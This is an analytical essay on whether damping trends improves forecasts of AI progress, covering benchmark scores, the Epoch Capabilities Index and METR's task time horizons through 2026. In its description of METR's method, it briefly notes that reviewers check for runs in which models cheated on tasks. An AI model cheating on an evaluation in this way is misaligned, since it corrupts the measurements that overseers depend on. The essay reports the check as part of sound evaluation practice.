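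Log-odds remove this effect. If $p$ is the share of questions answered correctly, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

They are 0 at a score of 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and 2.2 at 90%, and they have no upper or lower limit. A straight line in log-odds is a logistic curve in percent. Its ceiling is known in advance, which avoids the main difficulty in fitting S-curves. In this example, the log-odds rise by 1 every year:

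| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score (%) | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Gain in points | – | 7.2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

Suppose a forecaster predicts three years ahead, first from year 1 and then from year 4. Each forecast uses the latest yearly gain, and the damped forecasts also use a damping factor of 0.8.

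| Forecast three years ahead | From 11.9% | From 73.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percent | 33.5% | 142% |
| Damped trend in percent | 25.9% | 118% |
| Damped trend in log-odds | 48.8% | 95.0% |
| Straight line in log-odds (correct here) | 73.1% | 98.2% |

Damping the percentage worsens the already bad forecast from the low score. It improves the forecast from the high score, but a factor of 0.8 still gives an impossible 118%, and a factor of about 0.5 is needed to get a sensible 93%. Damping the log-odds makes both forecasts too low, because ability in this example never slows. So if damping improves forecasts of a score near its ceiling, that isn't evidence that ability is slowing.

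Benchmark scores seldom have a practical range of 0 to 100%. Guessing gives about 25% on questions with four options, and faulty questions can put the ceiling below 100%. A forecaster can allow for this by first converting the score into the share of the possible range it covers. If the floor is 0 and the true ceiling is 90%, for example, a score of 81% covers nine tenths of the range. Log-odds also magnify noise near the limits, since a rise from 98 to 99% counts about as much as one from 50 to 67%.

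### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than forecast. The forecast was too high only on the fourth benchmark, which tests recognition of images altered to fool the model.

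The MATH forecasters expected progress to continue at a roughly steady rate in log-odds, without slowing much. The best score was 6.9% when they started, and they expected a little over 50% by 2025. Their forecasts rose by about 0.7 in log-odds over the first ten months, to June 2022, and by about 0.65 a year after that. They greatly underestimated progress, because the actual rise by June 2022 was 2.6.

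That forecast was far too low only because Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question resolved. The record until then was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if Minerva had come out a day later. MATH was also a new benchmark, so there was hardly any past trend to extend or damp. Even so, the forecasters had clearly given too little weight to the chance of a jump. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of the distribution that a separate group, Samotsvety, had forecast for 2026.

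Forecasts for the following year were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scores the public forecasts that Steinhardt made in July 2022 for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, slightly less than Steinhardt expected, and MMLU rose slightly more than expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% the following March.

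Extending Minerva's jump in log-odds for another year would have given a forecast of about 93% on MATH, and a damping factor of 0.8 would have lowered it to 89%, but both are far too high. Damping brings the forecast closer to the actual score, but the main error would have been treating one jump as a trend.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A 2022 forecasting tournament asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about threats to humanity and about technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities they assigned to AI outcomes that later occurred. QuALITY is a reading-comprehension test.

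| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters more so than the experts. But both overestimated progress in some other technologies. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than took place.

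Across the 38 questions resolved so far, individual participants beat neither a no-change forecast nor a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts may have beaten the no-change forecast, but not the extrapolation. Most of these questions were not about AI benchmarks, and many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which simple rules work well.

### From compute and dates to scores

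Researchers can also predict scores from training compute. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested this on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Extrapolating to models with ten times as much compute gave an average absolute error of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a set of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Combining tasks helps because sudden jumps on single tasks partly average out. Forecasting is hardest before a score begins to rise steeply, since a score near the floor is little guide to when the rise will start.

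In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to the earlier models and forecast the best scores among later ones, then added more models to the fit and repeated the test. The simplest methods fitted an S-curve directly to release date or compute and had typical errors of about 12 percentage points. The most accurate approach extended a straight-line trend in general ability over time, then used an S-curve to convert ability into a score. Its typical error was 8.2 points when ability was measured by the main common factor in benchmark scores, and 9.5 points when it was measured by Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of longer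 forecasts.

For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings, which were available for almost all leading models. Their method extends the trend in ability without damping, and only the percentage score levels off, so its forecasts for January 2026 are a useful test of such extrapolation.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the same three benchmarks and two others (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results, which can also be used to score the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

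| Benchmark | Start | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | – | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

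RE-Bench is scored on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert and higher scores are possible, not as a percentage. The outcome covers only five of its seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues assumed little effort to get the best out of the models in their RE-Bench forecast, so it was bound to be cautious. They assumed the best published agent software in their other two forecasts in the table.

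The survey medians were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were also too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Damping their linear trend in Elo would have lowered all three of their forecasts, improving one and worsening two. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored models that gain accuracy by reasoning for longer before answering.

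Explaining their Cybench forecasts, some respondents said they had not extended the existing trend and simply thought the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores rise quickly once they are on the steep part of the S-curve, and forecast a figure close to the practical ceiling. Between 5 and 10% of the problems are probably faulty, but Epoch AI doubted that this explains why scores stopped near 81%, since 87% of all the problems had been solved by at least one model.

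Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which is not typical of forecasters. Even this group underestimated progress on two benchmarks and overestimated it on only one.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly anecdotal so far. One example is the time-horizon forecast that soon looked too low. Another is the January 2026 prediction by Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that by mid-year Cotra thought this prediction had failed, but on closer review found the case more ambiguous.

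### Do forecasters damp by eye?

The forecasts that were too low resemble those Harvey and Reimers observed when people continued graphs by eye. This may be because people start from the latest value and don't adjust it enough for the trend. A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected something similar, because the site displayed the current record next to the question. But under-adjustment can't explain why people also forecast too high on series with shallow trends. Harvey and Reimers found that both errors were larger when the data were noisier, and attributed them to people expecting the growth they are used to.

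They also describe an earlier experiment by Keren, who asked people in Canada and Israel to continue a table of food prices that had been rising exponentially. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, flattened the trend much less than the Canadians. This difference could help explain why AI experts in the 2022 tournament missed by less than superforecasters, and why both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

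The comparison is only suggestive, because experts may have known more. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were so low because the forecasters had missed Minerva's result. Damping by eye can't explain the original MATH forecast, since there was no trend to extend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks are poor material for testing trends because models soon reach their ceilings. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$, and a difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark $b$, so that

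$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The log-odds of a model's score rise linearly with its capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope is steeper when the questions are similar in difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3. A model with a capability of 1 scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. A model with a capability of 3 scores 95% and 50%, a gain of 22 points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one.

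Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. The original fit minimised the squared errors on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the fit unchanged, so the published index fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

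A single number doesn't show differences between skills, and new data can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but slightly behind it in Epoch AI's later data.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. Starting from 130 in June 2024 and adding 8 points a year gives 146 for June 2026. Damping that growth by a yearly factor of 0.8, applied month by month, gives 143. The best score by then was 162.5, so the undamped forecast would have been far too low, and damping would have made it slightly worse.

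Finding a change of slope in hindsight is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. *Rosetta Stone* tested its method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, and the method still reported one 38% of the time. In the real data, it estimated that growth was 1.95 times as fast after the break, just short of its own threshold of two.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, made a stronger test by checking how well different curves predicted later data. It used four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. With $y$ as the measure and $t$ as time, the candidates were:

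| Curve | Formula | How growth can change |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a+bt$ | It cannot |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Jump and new slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break | Up or down at the break |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$, $c\ge 0$ | Only upwards |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$, $c\ge 0$ | Only upwards |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, $p>1$ | Only upwards |
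| Exponential | $a+b\,e^{ct}$, $c>0$ | Only upwards |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Upwards, without limit by a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, forecast all the later data, then added one observation and repeated. The forecasts started in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the capabilities index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The analysts measured errors for the next observation and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had decided beforehand that the six-month error would be the main test. They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the major numbered releases, and checked whether dropping a few observations changed which curve did best.

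On three measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the test could not establish the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best. This may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training, or because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

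The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training is easiest. The split also benefits from hindsight, because by 2026 the analysts knew that reasoning models had been a turning point, which a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known.

### The missing damped curve

None of the eight curves lets growth fade smoothly. The piecewise line could bend downwards, and the reasoning split could have produced a shallower second line, but each would then continue at its new slope. The limits on the other curves ruled out a gradual slowdown. The limit on the exponential actually excluded the damped trend itself, whose forecast from level $\ell_t$ towards a ceiling $L$ is

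$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = L-(L-\ell_t)\,\phi^h$$

This is the exponential curve with a negative $b$ and $c=\ln\phi$, which is also negative when $\phi$ is below 1. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a single straight line underestimated progress on three measures, and that damping the line would have underestimated it further. It provides no evidence about whether to damp the steeper line for reasoning models.

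Allowing a negative $c$ would not settle that question, because the curve would have to slow down throughout its history. On data that had sped up, the fit would push $c$ towards zero and return a straight line. A better test would keep the line for reasoning models and damp it only from the last date in each fit. The analysts would need to set φ in advance, because the software would estimate φ = 1 from a short, straight record. If the damped version had smaller errors, that would suggest that recent slopes tend to weaken even when the data don't yet show a slowdown.

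The data so far can hardly distinguish straight-line from damped forecasts. Epoch AI later found that the best reasoning models' scores had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 161.7 for June 2026, and damping it with a yearly factor of 0.8 gives 160.6. The best model scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which contains both forecasts. At six months, the main forecast horizon in the April comparison, the two differ by only 0.4 points. The forecasts for August 2027 are 178 and 172.5, far enough apart for a single new score to favour one over the other.

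## Would damping have improved forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete?

Damping would have made forecasts of METR's time horizon worse for most of 2025 and 2026. The best model in February 2025 had a time horizon of about one hour. Extending the long-run trend for a year gives 3.3 hours, and a heavily damped version gives 2.4 hours, but the best model a year later had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The choice of which past years to fit mattered more than damping. The newest estimates are so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could go unnoticed for months.

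### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates, mostly from experts. It then has a model attempt each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.

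Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. With $t$ as the human time for a task and $p$ as the model's chance of success, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

Every time the task doubles in length, the log-odds of success fall by $b$. The log-odds are zero when $p$ is 50%, so the time horizon is $2^{a/b}$. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and $b$ is 0.5. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds are 1 and the model succeeds 73% of the time. On a four-hour task it succeeds 27% of the time. It succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

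Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method, as the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. It doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and the people who attempt them know as little about the project as a new hire would. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of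 the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

The estimates up to November 2025 in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so its current figures may differ a little.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
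| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |

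The doubling time depends on where the fit begins. Fitting the whole period since 2019 gives 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. Fitting from 2023 gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 107 to 161 days, and fitting from 2024 gives 89 days.

The answer also depends on the tasks. The January revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The new tasks thus changed the one-year forecast by a factor of 1.5, as much as a fairly strong damping factor would.

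The intervals widen at the top because few tasks are hard enough to test the newest models. The revised suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A new version followed in November, in which Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

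### A hindcast from February 2025

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and damps the growth with φ = 0.95 a month. Over twelve months, the forecast rises by

$$\frac{0.95\,(1-0.95^{12})}{1-0.95} \approx 8.7$$

months' worth of growth. With a seven-month doubling time, that is 1.25 doublings, which gives 2.4 hours. The total over all future months is 19 months' worth, so the forecast can never pass 6.6 hours. The table compares this with a four-month doubling, and takes a work week as 40 hours.

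| Forecast, in hours | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Same, φ = 0.95 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8 | 38 |
| Same, φ = 0.95 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| METR's estimate | 3.6 | 5.3 | 12 | about 40 |

Damping made all of these forecasts worse. After a year, switching from the seven-month to the four-month trend raises the forecast by a factor of 2.4, while damping lowers it by a factor of 1.4 or 1.8, depending on the trend. Damping has a larger effect at longer horizons, and by November 2026 it lowers the four-month forecast by a factor of 4.3, nearly as much as switching to the seven-month trend would.

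A damping factor of 0.95 a month is heavy. It equals 0.54 a year and halves the growth rate about every 13 months. With the milder factor of 0.8 a year, the forecasts for February 2026 are 2.9 and 6.3 hours, still further off than the undamped ones.

Measurement error doesn't account for the result for the seven-month trend. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, well above that trend's forecast of 3.3 hours. The interval includes the undamped four-month forecast of 8 hours, and the damped forecast of 4.5 hours falls just below it. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval from half an hour to 1.8 hours. But all the models attempted many of the same tasks, so some of the error is shared and affects estimates of growth between models less than the estimates for individual models.

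It is unclear whether a forecaster in early 2025 would have chosen the four-month trend. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR noted in the original time-horizon report of 2025 that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but they based this on only six models. A few months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. A 185-day doubling time would have given a forecast of only 3.9 hours for February 2026. A cautious forecaster might have averaged the seven-month and four-month growth rates, as shrinkage theory suggests when the recent slope is noisy. That average gives 5.1 hours, a better forecast than either damped one.

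Damping would have improved some expectations in 2025 that were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2.3 hours at the time, and revised it to 3.6 hours in January. Going from one hour to eight in six months takes a doubling every two months. Damping that trend with φ = 0.95 gives 5.7 hours, which is closer but still too high.

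### Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts

The same test works for Cotra's January 2026 forecast, which had a median time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. Reaching that from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours would require a doubling about every six months. Cotra gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Damping the median forecast with φ = 0.95 a month would have lowered it to about 15 hours, a level that Claude Mythos Preview had passed by May.

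In March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, partly because of how the model did on the longest tasks. It solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December takes a doubling every three and a half months, close to the rate that METR later reported.

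Judging by the November figure of about a work week, the March forecast may have been too high. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five more months. Damping the March forecast with φ = 0.95 would have lowered it to about 60 hours. The January forecast's 80th percentile now looks about right. On this evidence, damping would have improved the March forecast but made the January forecast worse.

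The March forecast's starting point may have been wrong, though, rather than its growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6's interval is so wide that its true figure could easily have been 8 hours instead of 12. A forecaster who suspects that should lower the starting level, because damping only reduces the growth. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models than GPT-6 Astra, so the year's final figure could be higher.

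Cotra raised the further difficulty that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. A month-long software project, unlike debugging one failing test, usually splits into parts that different people can do. If models can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might complete projects of almost any size. The time horizon could then suddenly grow much faster than any straight line on a log scale, without an equally large jump in ability. Cotra thought this would probably not work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

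### The S-curve of February 2026

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the most detailed case that growth would flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by their fit growth was already slowing.

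The S-curve matched the past data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But Ge and colleagues had fitted the S-curve by minimising squared error in raw time, the same measure used in the comparison, and the last few models dominate a fit made that way. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the times. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made the comparison unfair, and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

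The fit implies a ceiling of three to four hours, because a logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, here around June 2025, when the best models in the paper's data had time horizons of roughly an hour and a half to two hours. METR had already estimated 4.8 hours on the same suite for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, though with an interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and even the lower end of its interval was above the implied ceiling.

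Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth were. They wrote that they were not trying "to establish a rigorous forecast" of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. It would be unfair to score the S-curve as a failed prediction, but the curve illustrates how unreliable a ceiling estimated from early data can be. METR, which had seen no evidence of a slowdown, avoids logistic fits because of this unreliability.

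Their second model, which is more relevant to damping, treats a language model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the ability to reason step by step. They estimated inflection points of November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as one component after another levels off.

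For example, suppose three components each double a model's capability every year until they level off. Capability grows eightfold a year at first, fourfold after the first component stops improving, twofold after the next and then not at all. Unless researchers find a new component, the growth rate falls in steps, similar to the gradual decline under damping. Ge and colleagues thought that only knowledge of the field could settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

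This two-part model stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling every seven months from one hour in February 2025 gives only about five hours by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that in February 2026, so the model's forecasts were too low even before its predicted plateau. The November update shows no plateau since then.

### Several curves fit the same data

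*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compared four curves for how ability grows over time, with ability measured on the scale of the logarithm of human time. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off like a damped trend in logarithms.

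Moss found that all four fitted the data through GPT-5.2 about equally well. They disagreed about when models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month:

| Curve for ability | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | – |

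A METR researcher replied that the other curves would probably fit the older models, going back to GPT-2, less well than a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss then added all the older data, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the early models produced a visible kink that no smooth curve followed closely.

A curve with a ceiling fits as closely as a straight line, so the straight line's close fit can't rule out damping. But this result doesn't give forecasters a reason to damp the trend. When Moss fitted a power law that could either slow down or speed up, the fit favoured speeding up. Epoch AI compared eight curves by scoring their forecasts instead of their fits, and found that time horizons had sped up, but it didn't include a damped curve.

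Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists. This is a good objection to reading the time horizon as a measure of general capability. But a forecast that models will complete 40-hour tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong whatever scale best represents capability, so forecasters can still compare damped and straight trends by their errors in hours.

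### Are human times a good measure of difficulty?

METR assumes that doubling the length of a task makes it harder for a model by the same amount at every length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating how difficult each task was for the models and fitting a flexible curve between that difficulty and the time the task takes humans. The curve was close to METR's assumption for most lengths, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

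Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's assumption did, mostly for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods almost agreed. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their estimates of ability, which use every task a model attempted, the results almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons.

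An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could make growth look faster while models cross it, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast after they had passed it. Longer tasks are a bigger worry, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the suite's limit of about 30 hours should follow the same line. The time horizon will flatten if difficulty rises steeply beyond some length, even if ability keeps growing steadily, and it will jump if there is another easy stretch. A forecaster could mistake either for a change in the pace of AI progress.

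The human times are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed attempts, estimated times and small numbers of attempts. Including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

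The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number shifts the line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would be shorter than a typical expert's. The true time horizon would then be growing faster than METR's estimates. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this and asked METR for it.

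The choice of damping factor depends more on the slope than on the level, so these checks are mostly reassuring about the trend up to early 2026. They are less informative about the work-week estimate, which depends on the new and longer tasks.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

A steady trend on METR's tasks may still predict ordinary work poorly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on research and engineering tasks that their own staff gave to models. Naam used the time horizon at 80% success and converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units. For the same models, the converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

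The difference is larger still for the best models. Naam's converted figure for the frontier on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. The two internal time horizons were therefore about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied.

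Critics raised three objections, which Naam discusses in an addendum. One is that the capabilities index may be a poor guide to time horizons. The 26.7-hour figure does look high. If the work-week estimate is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures are, and $b$ is about 0.5, the same model's time horizon at 80% success would be only about six hours. That would reduce the difference from OpenAI's figure to a factor of about 30, which is still very large.

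Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal tasks. But a lead by Anthropic can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, because those compare the same models on both measures.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Staff may give a model tasks that it cannot complete, however short they are, perhaps because it lacks access to something or the request is unclear. If 15% of tasks are like this, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With $b$ at 0.5, that shortens its 80% time horizon by a factor of about seven. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the model has no 80% time horizon, even if it completes all the others.

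Time horizons at 80% success are uncertain even on METR's own task suite. METR estimated 42 minutes for what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5. Moss estimated about 5 minutes, using a statistical model that allows for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

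A comparison at 50% success is less sensitive to all this. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new suite. Impossible tasks can explain only a small part of this difference, because if 15% were impossible, the time horizon on the rest would be less than twice as long.

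The nature of the work probably explains more of it. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

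A lower level doesn't by itself imply slower growth. OpenAI's figure rose from 23% in March to 46%, or by about 1.05 in log-odds. With $b$ at 0.5, that is about two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, close to the rate on METR's suite. This conflicts with the slow growth Naam found at 80% success, though a fixed share of impossible tasks would hold down the 80% figure more than the 50% one. OpenAI's staff may also have learned over those months which tasks to hand over, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the models.

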